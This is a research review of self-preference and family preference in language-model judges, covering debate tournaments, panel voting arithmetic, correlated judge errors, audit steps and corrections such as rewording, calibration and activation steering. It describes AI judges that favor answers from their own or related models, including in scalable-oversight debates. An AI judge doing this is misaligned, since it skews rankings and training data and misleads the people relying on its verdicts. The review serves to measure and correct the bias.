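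More recent models changed their minds so rarely that a family effect would be hard to detect. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models discuss 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. One committee had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, another had the related models GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, and the third had Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. The models replied to one another under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. After each reply, they stated their own answer and how far they agreed with the other's argument. The table shows the results for two-member discussions.

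| Committee | Replies in strong agreement, neutral tone (%) | Replies leaning toward disagreement, hostile tone (%) | Changed answers, all tones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 87.3 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Same family | 69.7 | 23.0 | 5.2 |
| Mixed families | 66.7 | 43.7 | 4.8 |

When told to be hostile, members of the mixed committee were more willing to disagree, but members of the same-family committee were hardly more likely to change their answers. Qian sampled 667 replies from each committee. If nearly all of them could be compared, the rates amount to about 35 changed answers in the same-family committee and 32 in the mixed one. Across whole discussions, including those with three members, 92.2 to 96.6 percent of final answers matched the initial ones.

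These rates include turns in which the two members already agreed, so they don't measure yielding alone. Similar models probably start with the same answer more often, which gives them fewer chances to yield. Only Terra sits on all three committees, so the rates also depend on how persuasive the other members are and how open they are to persuasion. A better comparison would count only disagreements, as Choi and colleagues did, and pair Terra with each of the other models on the same questions.

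When a peer leaned toward disagreement and a member replied with strong agreement, the member changed its answer in every such case in the same-model and same-family committees, but in only 55 percent of cases in the mixed committee. These figures measure how often members that had already conceded in their replies also changed their answers, so they don't show whether members concede more often to peers of their own family.

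Models can also yield without changing their answers. In the mixed committee, Qwen3.8-27B rated its agreement with its own earlier statement after reading a peer's objection and, separately, after reading neutral filler text. In 46 of 55 cases, its most likely rating was "completely agree" after the filler but only "mostly agree" after the objection, even though its chosen answer remained almost certain. Counting only changed answers would miss this softening, whether the objection came from a model of the same family or a different one.

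## How far does it move the verdict of a debate judge or a panel?

A family preference as strong as the one Awuni and colleagues measured could tip close debates and panel votes. It is unclear whether debate judges have such a preference, because the main tournaments between different models were poorly suited to detecting it. On a panel, the effect depends on how many judges are from the same family as each candidate. Mixing families reduces the effect, but judges from different developers still make many of the same mistakes.

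### What a small preference does to a debate ranking

Researchers often rank debaters with Elo ratings, a system from chess. The difference between the ratings of two debaters, $E_A$ and $E_B$, gives the probability that A wins:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

Debaters with equal Elo ratings each win half their debates, and a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64 percent win rate. Suppose debaters A and B are equally persuasive, but the judge belongs to A's family. If the average lift of 0.067 from Awuni and colleagues' experiment carried over to debates, A would win 56.7 percent of the time instead of 50, equal to a lead of about 47 points. The same lead would raise a 75 percent win rate to about 80 percent. This is only an illustration, because the lift was measured on judgments of ordinary answers and could be larger or smaller in debates.

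In a 2024 debate tournament, Khan and colleagues saw "no clear sign" that judges ranked debaters built on the judge's own model higher. The tournament had 20 debaters built from four models, in versions that chose among several drafts or revised their arguments after criticism. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches first, followed by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Changing the judge did change the order of some debaters.

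Having several judges rate the same matches is the right comparison, but the result is weak evidence against a preference. The researchers report their impression of the rankings without estimating the size of the effect, and a 47-point shift would not reorder debaters whose ratings are further apart than that. GPT-4-Turbo also chose the most persuasive drafts for every debater that wrote more than one, so the judges saw the Claude arguments that a GPT model preferred. This could have hidden a GPT judge's preference for GPT arguments.

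Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, speculated that Gemini judges favored their own family in a smaller tournament. The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, one of which submitted the best of four drafts. Each debater made only an opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged a sample of 512 debates. The researchers suspected favoritism because GPT-3.5, the only debater that Google had not built, received a lower rating than its general ability would suggest, both from this judge and from Gemini Pro 1.0.

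GPT-3.5 may argue worse than its results on other tasks suggest, and no outside judge rated these debates to check. GPT-3.5 served as a judge elsewhere in the study, but not in the tournament. If every pairing came up equally often, GPT-3.5 took part in only about 205 debates, so chance alone could move its win rate by almost 7 points in either direction, which is as large as the preference in the illustration. Google built Gemma 7B and both Gemini judges, yet Gemma 7B did relatively better with Pro 1.0 than with the other Gemini judge.

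Two newer studies add little on this point, because both sides of each debate came from the same model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge from the same family decided whether the answer was right. In three of five model pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than when only the proposer argued. A critic from the judge's own family can therefore help the judge reject wrong answers from that family. The experiment does not show whether a judge or critic from another family would have caught more of them.

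Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, used questions that people disagree on, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Each judge declared ties about equally often no matter which model supplied the debaters. The researchers say this is compatible with self-preference, but we can't tell from the share of ties whose arguments a judge favors. They also conclude that judges tend to keep their initial stance. If so, a debater related to the judge could gain an advantage when it chooses its own side, because it is more likely to share the judge's opinion and argue for it.

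### A tournament that could settle it

A better test would use debaters and judges from at least three families, in every combination. Each pair of debaters would argue every question twice, swapping sides, so neither gains from defending the easier answer. Every judge would then read the same transcripts with names removed, once with each debater first.

Suppose a GPT debater faces a Claude debater in a series of debates. A Gemini judge picks the GPT debater in 55 percent of them, a GPT judge in 62 percent and a Claude judge in 48 percent. The GPT debater is probably a little more persuasive, and the GPT and Claude judges each favor the debater from their own family by about 7 percentage points. If all three judges had picked the GPT debater 62 percent of the time, there would be no sign of family preference.

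With more families, a regression can combine all the results:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,(r_{jA} - r_{jB})$$

Here $\theta$ is a debater's persuasiveness with all judges, $r_{jA}$ is 1 if judge $j$ belongs to A's family and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the family preference. A $\gamma$ of 0.27 corresponds to the 47 Elo points above. Separating family preference from self-preference requires debaters that include other models from the judges' families, not just the judges' own models.

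A study would need about 870 debates per judge to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6.7-point difference between two judges, if their verdicts were independent. It should need fewer if both judges read the same transcripts, because they will often agree about which side argued better.

The tournament could also help explain any preference judges show for debaters from their own model family. In one version of their debates, Khan and colleagues let debaters present only quotations from the story, and judges became more accurate. Quotations contain almost none of the debater's own wording, so if the family preference disappeared in this version, the debater's style would be the likely cause.

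### How related judges change a panel's vote

Asking the same judge repeatedly evens out random variation but does not remove a preference that affects every vote. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by about 4 points with three votes and did not rise further with more votes.

The effect of adding other judges is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and three judges vote independently. A judge from the first candidate's family picks it 56.7 percent of the time, and a neutral judge picks it 50 percent of the time. If the three judges pick the first candidate with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, it wins the majority with probability

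$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3$$

This is 53.4 percent for a panel of one related judge and two neutral ones. The table gives the results for other panels and the first candidate's average share of the votes.

| Panel | First candidate wins the vote (%) | First candidate's average share of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One related judge, two neutral | 53.4 | 52.2 |
| Two related judges, one neutral | 56.7 | 54.5 |
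| Three related judges | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Three related judges that always agree | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| One judge from each candidate's family, one neutral | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A panel of three judges from one model family gives a model from that family a larger advantage than one such judge does, because a majority vote removes some of the randomness in the individual verdicts but not the preference the judges share. A single judge would choose that model 56.7 percent of the time, while a panel of nine would choose it 66.1 percent of the time if the judges' verdicts were independent. If the judges always agree, the panel's rate stays at 56.7 percent.

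If two neutral judges always agree, they outvote the related judge whenever it disagrees with them, so the first candidate wins 50 percent of the votes instead of 53.4.

A small advantage on each question can decide the result of a whole benchmark. With one related judge on the panel and 1,000 independent questions, the first candidate would win about 534 to 466 on average and would finish ahead of an equally good rival about 98 percent of the time. If one candidate were clearly better, the same advantage would rarely change which one finished first.

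### Votes and average scores

When judges give scores, a panel can average them or count each judge's preferred answer as one vote. Averaging reflects how strongly each judge prefers an answer, so one judge with a strong preference can decide the result. Suppose a judge scores an answer from its own model family 1 point above a rival's, while two outside judges each score the rival's answer 0.2 points higher. The rival wins the vote two to one, but the same-family answer has the higher average.

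Voting gives more influence than averaging to several judges that share a slight preference. If two judges score a model from their own family 0.1 points above its rival, and an unrelated judge scores the rival 1 point higher, the model from their family wins the vote but the rival has the higher average. The better method for limiting favoritism therefore depends on whether the panel has one strongly partial judge or several mildly partial ones.

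*Replacing Judges with Juries*, the 2024 paper that proposed mixed panels, used voting to decide whether answers were correct. For scores from 1 to 5, it used the average because three judges often produced no clear majority. Voting first and averaging only when there was no majority gave the same final ranking of the models.

### Who gains from a panel's membership

The panel in that paper was made up of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three relatively small models from different developers. The researchers compared the share of answers each judge accepted with the share people accepted. On one set of multi-step questions, each model rated its own answers more generously than the other judges did. Across all the multi-step questions, the panel's deviations from the human verdicts had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the most erratic judge. In a separate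 ranking of chat models, GPT-4, judging alone, ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human votes ranked it fourth.

These results suggest that a mixed panel dilutes each judge's preference for its own work, although averaging out ordinary mistakes also made the deviations smaller. But a panel with one judge per family is balanced only between the families on it, and this panel had judges from the GPT, Claude and Command R families but none from Mistral. With the preference assumed in the table, a GPT candidate would beat an equally good Claude candidate 50 percent of the time, but an equally good Mistral candidate 53.4 percent of the time.

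A model family gains more when it supplies two of the three judges. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. On the same assumptions, this panel would pick a Gemini candidate over an equally good one from an unrelated family 56.7 percent of the time. A single Gemini judge would pick it exactly as often, so the Qwen judge would not reduce the advantage.

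Judges can also favor candidates trained on their output, as the experiments on preference leakage showed. If a small company's model learned from GPT and Gemini answers, two of the three judges on a panel of GPT, Claude and Gemini may favor it, even if the panel looks neutral.

### Whether a panel beats its best judge

Mixed panels were meant to be more accurate as well as less biased. *Replacing Judges with Juries* used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the judges agreed with people, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 on three sets of factual questions, while GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

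The panel's advantage over its own members was much smaller. Claude 3 Haiku alone scored 0.749 on the first set and 0.873 on the third, where it beat the panel. Part of GPT-4's weakness came from its instructions, since telling it not to overthink the comparison with the reference answer raised its score on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found no clear advantage for a panel over the best single judge. Nine models from seven families took three language tests of 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The correct answer in these three tests was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses to a request.

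| Test | Panel's accuracy (%) | Best single judge's accuracy (%) | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 1.99 |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because identifying that judge requires the correct answers. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so someone without those answers could easily have chosen the wrong one. A panel that does not beat the best judge can still protect against choosing a poor one.

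*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for juries that take the median of several judges' scores. None of its three juries was clearly more accurate than the best single judge on any set of questions. A jury of three language models also gave the same wrong answer as Jev, a specialized decision model, on 82 of 83 questions that Jev got wrong with high confidence. This agreement could also mean that some of the answers marked correct were wrong.

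Feng and colleagues report that panels outperformed their best member, but they measured consistency instead of accuracy. They counted verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places and sets of verdicts that contradicted one another, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Panels reduced these inconsistencies by 2 to 15 percent. This gain isn't evidence of impartiality, because a panel that always preferred Gemini answers could be perfectly consistent. Having copies of one model discuss the answers before judging usually increased inconsistency. For Qwen3-4B on the easier questions, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose from 13 to 33 percent.

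### What agreement between judges is worth

A unanimous verdict is strong evidence only if the judges are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time on two-option questions. If their errors are independent, they are all right on 51.2 percent of questions and all wrong on 0.8 percent, so a unanimous verdict is right 98.5 percent of the time. If they always give the same answer, a unanimous verdict is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

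Kohli's judges were far from independent. On MNLI, all nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. The effective number of votes in the table summarizes this dependence. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

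The average correlation on MNLI was 0.391, so the nine judges' votes are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The number measures how much averaging the votes reduces random error. As Hossain and colleagues point out, it does not predict how often a majority will be right.

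Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Some of the dependence on other items could come from ambiguity, since the judges may share a reasonable interpretation that most people did not choose.

In the three language tests, the judges classified sentences rather than assessing other models' answers, so family preference cannot explain their shared errors. Sharing a family also made little difference. On MNLI, the correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within the same developer and 0.39 across developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

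Hossain and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93 percent accurate on RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Adding weaker models to a panel made its votes more independent. On RewardBench, six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.83. The larger panel's majority verdict was still less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5 percent compared with 93.3), but it was more accurate on a set of safety judgments (71.3 percent compared with 68.0).

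When judges are related to a candidate, agreement can make their preference for it look like a well-supported verdict. In the example with two equally good candidates, each related judge picks the related candidate 56.7 percent of the time. Three such judges, deciding independently, unanimously pick it 18.2 percent of the time and its rival 8.1 percent of the time, so it wins 69 percent of the unanimous verdicts. Some developers keep only unanimous verdicts when they select training data, which would strengthen the preference.

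Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between candidates look more certain than it is. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each compared 100 pairs of responses. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Treating each pair as one observation lowered it to 1.52, which is not significant. In 28 percent of repeated samples from one category of questions, the difference was significant only when the researchers treated the votes as independent.

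## How can the bias be checked for and corrected in practice?

The best way to check for family preference is to give the same answers to judges from several families and compare their verdicts. Correcting the bias is harder. Several remedies reduce the measured favoritism, but researchers have tested most of them only on judges' own answers, so their effect on family preference is largely unknown.

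### An audit, step by step

Suppose a team wants to rank six models from four families and has one judge from each family. With 200 prompts, it could proceed as follows:

1. Collect all the answers and remove names and anything else that states who wrote them.
2. Have every judge compare all 15 pairs of answers to each prompt, once in each order. This takes 24,000 judgments.
3. Compute the same-family lift for each candidate.
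4. Ask people to compare a sample of the pairs without telling them who wrote the answers or how the judges voted.
5. Recompute the lift on many random resamples of the prompts to see how much it varies.

If a judge is also a candidate, the team should report the results for its own answers separately from those for its siblings' answers.

The lift means little if a judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked this by showing each of 20 models 100 pairs of answers whose quality scores differed by at least 2.5 points out of 10. Seven models picked the better answer less than 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so only 55 percent of the time, which is surprising for such a capable model. It may have struggled with the required one-letter reply, so reading some of the raw output is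 worthwhile before dismissing a judge.

Human labels are most useful for pairs where the related judge and the outside judges disagree. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used three outside models to decide which choices were justified. People agreed with the outside models on 80.2 percent of 283 decisions. But when the outside models judged Llama's choice of its own summary unjustified, people agreed only 43.8 percent of the time. If people had to pick one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama in most of these cases. This problem could easily go unnoticed in a random sample of pairs.

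Labeling the disagreements need not be expensive. Yang and colleagues estimate that having three people score 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500. At the same rates, having three people compare 300 pairs would cost $750 to $1,125, if comparing a pair took no longer than scoring an answer.

To resample, the team draws 200 prompts at random from its 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the judgments on each prompt together, recomputes the lift, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the results. Treating the 24,000 judgments as independent would make the interval too narrow, because judgments on the same prompt concern the same answers. When Yang and colleagues resampled their 100 prompts, a self-preference score of 0.307 had an interval of 0.259 to 0.350. With an interval that wide, a lift would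 have to be about 0.046 or more to be distinguishable from zero. Halving the width requires about four times as many prompts.

### When only one family can judge

If both candidates are equally related to the judge, family preference should have little effect on which one wins. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this approach to compare setups of a system that looks up documents before answering. GPT-5.1 writes and judges all the answers, so authorship alone gives neither setup an advantage. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the statistical tests compare the setups query by query. The design removes favoritism toward an author, but GPT-5.1 might still favor the style of a setup that produces more familiar wording.

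As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged a sample of 50 queries. If two judges agree on 80 percent of a sample that small, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the check can reveal a serious problem but not a small bias. The direction of the disagreements also matters, since ten that all favor the same setup are more worrying than ten that split evenly.

When the candidates come from different families, the team can't calculate a lift from a single judge's verdicts, because it has no outside verdicts to subtract. Adding judges from the same family doesn't help, since they may share the first judge's preference. For questions with known answers, the team can adapt the method of Roytburg and colleagues and check whether the judge accepts wrong answers more often from models in its own family than from unrelated models. For open-ended requests, the team needs human verdicts for comparison.

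Without either check, the team should treat small leads as undecided. Awuni and colleagues measured lifts of 0.034 to 0.084, so if the judge's family leads another by 0.05 in average support, family preference alone could explain it.

### Hiding names and rewording answers

Hiding names takes little effort, but it removes only the effect of the names. In the story-constraint experiment by Chae and colleagues, hiding the labels removes nearly all of the bias, because most judges showed almost no self-preference when they couldn't see them. Differences in quality can't explain the label effects, since only the label changed. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the judges favored their own answers without seeing any names, so the cause must lie in the text. A team should also check for less obvious labels, such as file names or an answer that mentions its developer.

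Rewording is meant to remove clues to authorship from the text itself. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng used multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each answer had a chosen option and a short explanation. A separate model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. The table shows the results for four of the nine judges. The middle columns cover only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

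| Judge | Picked the right answer, original wording (%) | Picked the right answer, two synonyms (%) | Change in accuracy over all cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | −0.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 0.1 |

The gains are modest, and three of the four judges still picked their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Rewording can also make a judge reject its own correct answers. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, the strongest judge in the main experiment.

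Worse wording is probably not the main reason for the gains. In 2,500 comparisons, people found no difference in quality between the original and reworded answers, and rewording affected judges less when they compared two other models' answers. But when Roytburg and colleagues reran this setup without rewording, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B supported their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers. Only Llama-4-Scout supported its own more, by 6.5 points. The first two judges showed no measurable favoritism for rewording to remove, so any benefit for them probably has another cause.

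Restyling programs without changing their output gave uneven results. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 23 to 55 percent when its own program was wrong and GPT-3.5's was right. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy against GPT-4o stayed at 37 percent.

Rewording answers addresses bias from recognizable or familiar style, but it doesn't help when a judge agrees with its own mistake. Mahbub and Feng use this to explain why having the judge paraphrase the competing answer backfired. They didn't test rewording on answers from sibling models. In the preference leakage experiments, rewriting answers to remove style reduced judges' bias toward models trained on their output, but much of it remained, and the same could be true of siblings. A fair ranking would probably require rewording every candidate's answers, and Mahbub and Feng reworded only one answer in each pair.

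### Leaving out related judges

A team can avoid the bias by never letting a judge score models from its own family. Mahbub and Feng recommend this for a judge's own answers. The rule works whatever causes the preference and doesn't require estimating its size.

Excluding judges from scoring their own family can create a new bias, because each candidate then faces a different panel. Suppose a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini candidate are equally good. The GPT judge gives every answer 8 points, the Claude judge 7 and the Gemini judge 6. If no judge scores its own family, the Gemini candidate averages 7.5 and the GPT candidate 6.5. The Gemini candidate scores higher only because its panel is more lenient. The team therefore has to adjust for how strict each judge is.

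An evaluation team can avoid same-family favoritism in pairwise comparisons by counting only judges unrelated to both candidates. With one judge from each of four model families, two judges remain for any pair of candidates from two of those families. Using fewer judges makes the result noisier and may exclude the most accurate judge.

A balanced panel keeps all its judges, but their preferences for their own families cancel out only between the families on the panel, and only if those preferences are about equally strong. Both approaches also depend on knowing which models are related, and company names can be a poor guide to that.

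### Judging one criterion at a time

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by changing the judge's instructions. They first measured it on pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 points apart. The self-preference score is

$$\text{score} = P(\text{picks own answer in both orders}) - P(\text{picks target answer in both orders})$$

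The score is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline rate from pairs written by two other models, one of which serves as the target. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43.4 percent, for a score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, meaning it tended to reject its own answers. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 0.024, but the later DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.226. Because a new version can behave very differently from the last, a team should repeat its audit whenever it changes the judge.

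The baseline corrects only for position bias, although Yang and colleagues say it removes general preferences for length and style. Each answer in a pair serves as the target once, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. If LongCat writes in a style that every judge likes, its score will be high even if it doesn't favor itself. Checking how other judges voted on the same pairs would reveal this.

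To reduce self-preference, researchers had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won the most criteria won overall. This is meant to keep one appealing feature, such as familiar formatting, from deciding the verdict. Across four judges with high self-preference scores, the scores fell by 31.5 percent on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9 percent, which implies an average drop of only about 10 to 19 percent for the other three, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average.

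The method requires longer replies but no retraining, and the judges remained about as good at recognizing clearly better answers. The test adjusts for quality as rated by GPT and Gemini, and people agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs in 79.8 percent of deliberately difficult cases. But the score still includes general preferences for style, so the method may have made judges less sensitive to style in any answer, not just their own. Giving judges criteria does not guarantee impartiality either, since self-preference in the medical study was about the same with and without a rubric.

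### Correcting the scores

The simplest statistical correction is to subtract the preference that the audit found. Yi's lift of 0.076 implies a preference of about 0.057 if all four judges favor their own families equally. Subtracting it can correct a ranking, but it can't identify which individual verdicts were wrong, so it helps little in selecting training data. The subtraction would also be a mistake if the Yi judge had detected real strengths that the others missed.

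*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human choices to correct individual verdicts. Suppose that when a judge is 80 percent confident in an answer from its own family, people prefer that answer only 65 percent of the time. The method then lowers the judge's confidence toward 65 percent. It does this for several groups of pairs at once, such as those in which one answer is longer or only one comes from the judge's family. For a group $g$, the bias is

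$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[Y - f \mid g,\ f \in I\right]\right|$$

Here $f$ is the judge's confidence that the first answer is better, $Y$ is 1 if people prefer that answer and 0 otherwise, and $I$ is a range of confidence, such as 70 to 80 percent. The bias is the largest average gap between the judge's confidence and people's choices in any range.

The paper reports smaller gaps and better predictions of human choices on five benchmarks. The team can correct a gap without knowing its cause. But a judge that is overconfident about every answer will also be overconfident about its family's, so a gap measured only on those answers isn't evidence of family preference. The mathematical guarantee also weakens as same-family pairs become rarer, so it's important to label enough of them. The method uses human preference as its standard, so it will keep any bias that people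 share with the judge.

UDA needs no human labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, used the average ratings of ten judges as the target instead. They started with Elo ratings, in which a model's rating $R$ changes after each comparison:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + K(r - \hat{p})$$

The result $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}$ is the expected chance of winning, and $K$ is normally fixed at 32. Between equally rated models, a win adds 16 points. UDA uses a small neural network to choose $K$ and replace $r$ with a value between 0 and 1. The network's input describes how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's answer to the same prompt. If the winning answer closely resembled the judge's, the network might set $K$ to 10 and $r$ to 0.6, and the win would add only one point.

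The researchers trained the network on 500 prompts and tested it on 100 new ones. Before the correction, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21 percent below to 56 percent above the average rating from the other judges. Afterward, they ranged from 15 percent below to 4 percent above. This comparison uses ratings of the same answers, so it adjusts for quality that the other judges recognize. But training pulls the judges toward one another, so these gaps would probably shrink even if the ratings became no more accurate.

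Agreement with people is a better test. UDA raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81, but averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave 0.89. A team that can run all ten judges is therefore better off using the average, and UDA is more likely to help a team that can run only one judge on new prompts. These correlations are imprecise because there were only ten models to rate.

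Another version of UDA, which had no information about the judge's own answer, made the judges agree slightly more, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 found without correction. Greater agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that a correction works.

Pulling judges toward the average can also make accurate judges less accurate. Suppose one judge overrates a model by 60 points, another underrates it by 30 and a third rates it correctly. Their average error is +10. Moving each judge halfway to the average leaves errors of +35, −10 and +5. The total size of the errors falls from 90 to 50, but the accurate judge is now 5 points off. The average error is still +10, so a bias that most judges share remains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn that UDA may over-correct strong judges such as GPT-4o.

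### Changing the judge's activations

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove self-preference from Llama-3.1-8B by adding a direction to its activations while it judged. They looked for a direction that separated biased choices from unbiased ones, either by averaging the difference in activations or by training a direction to change the verdict. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model to make the same choices as the three outside models. The table shows how often each method reversed the original choice.

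| Method | Unjustified choices of own summary reversed (%) | Justified choices of own summary reversed (%) | Justified choices of GPT-3.5's summary reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Trained direction, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Average difference, authors shown | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Trained direction, authors shown | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |

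The changes behind the 97 percent figure also reversed many good verdicts. Suppose a judge makes 100 choices. It picks its own summary 60 times, 20 of them without justification, and correctly picks the other summary 40 times, so it is right 80 times. Adding the average difference with authors hidden would reduce the number of correct choices to about 55, and the trained direction would reduce it to about 61. Fine-tuning would raise it to about 82. The researchers seem to have fine-tuned the model on examples they also used for testing, so the fine-tuning result may be too favorable. A prompt warning about self-preference reversed none of the unjustified choices.

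The test adjusts for quality using the three outside models' verdicts. But people agreed with those verdicts in fewer than half of the supposedly biased cases, so many of the "corrected" choices may already have been right. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial judges, and the main results cover only one judge and one kind of task.

Roytburg and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, later warned that such remedies may target a judge's uncertainty instead of its favoritism. On questions where the judge's own answer had lost, its uncertainty about that answer correlated at 0.85 with its uncertainty about other models' losing answers. A remedy might therefore change how the judge handles difficult questions without changing its extra support for its own answers.

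### Written reasoning

Written reasoning greatly reduced the effect of family labels in the discussion experiment by Soffer and colleagues, but it didn't reliably reduce self-preference in judges. When Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason before comparing mathematical solutions, Qwen2.5-14B's extra support for its own wrong solutions rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The two figures come from different numbers of questions, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes raised self-preference slightly.

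These results can both be true because reasoning tends to lead a model back to its own answer. Soffer and colleagues tested only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so returning to its answer meant resisting the wrong majority. The mathematics retest used only questions that the judge had answered incorrectly, so doing the same meant repeating the mistake.

In the discussions, peers also gave a letter without an explanation, so the family label was one of the few reasons to trust it. Working through the question gave the model better evidence than the label. A judge, by contrast, already sees both solutions, and its reasoning may rely on the same methods and false beliefs that produced its own solution.

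To find out whether reasoning makes a judge fairer and not just more accurate, a team needs to compare how much reasoning reduces the judge's support for its own wrong answers with how much it reduces support for other models' wrong answers. The same comparison, using answers from other models in the judge's family instead of the judge's own, would show whether reasoning reduces family preference.
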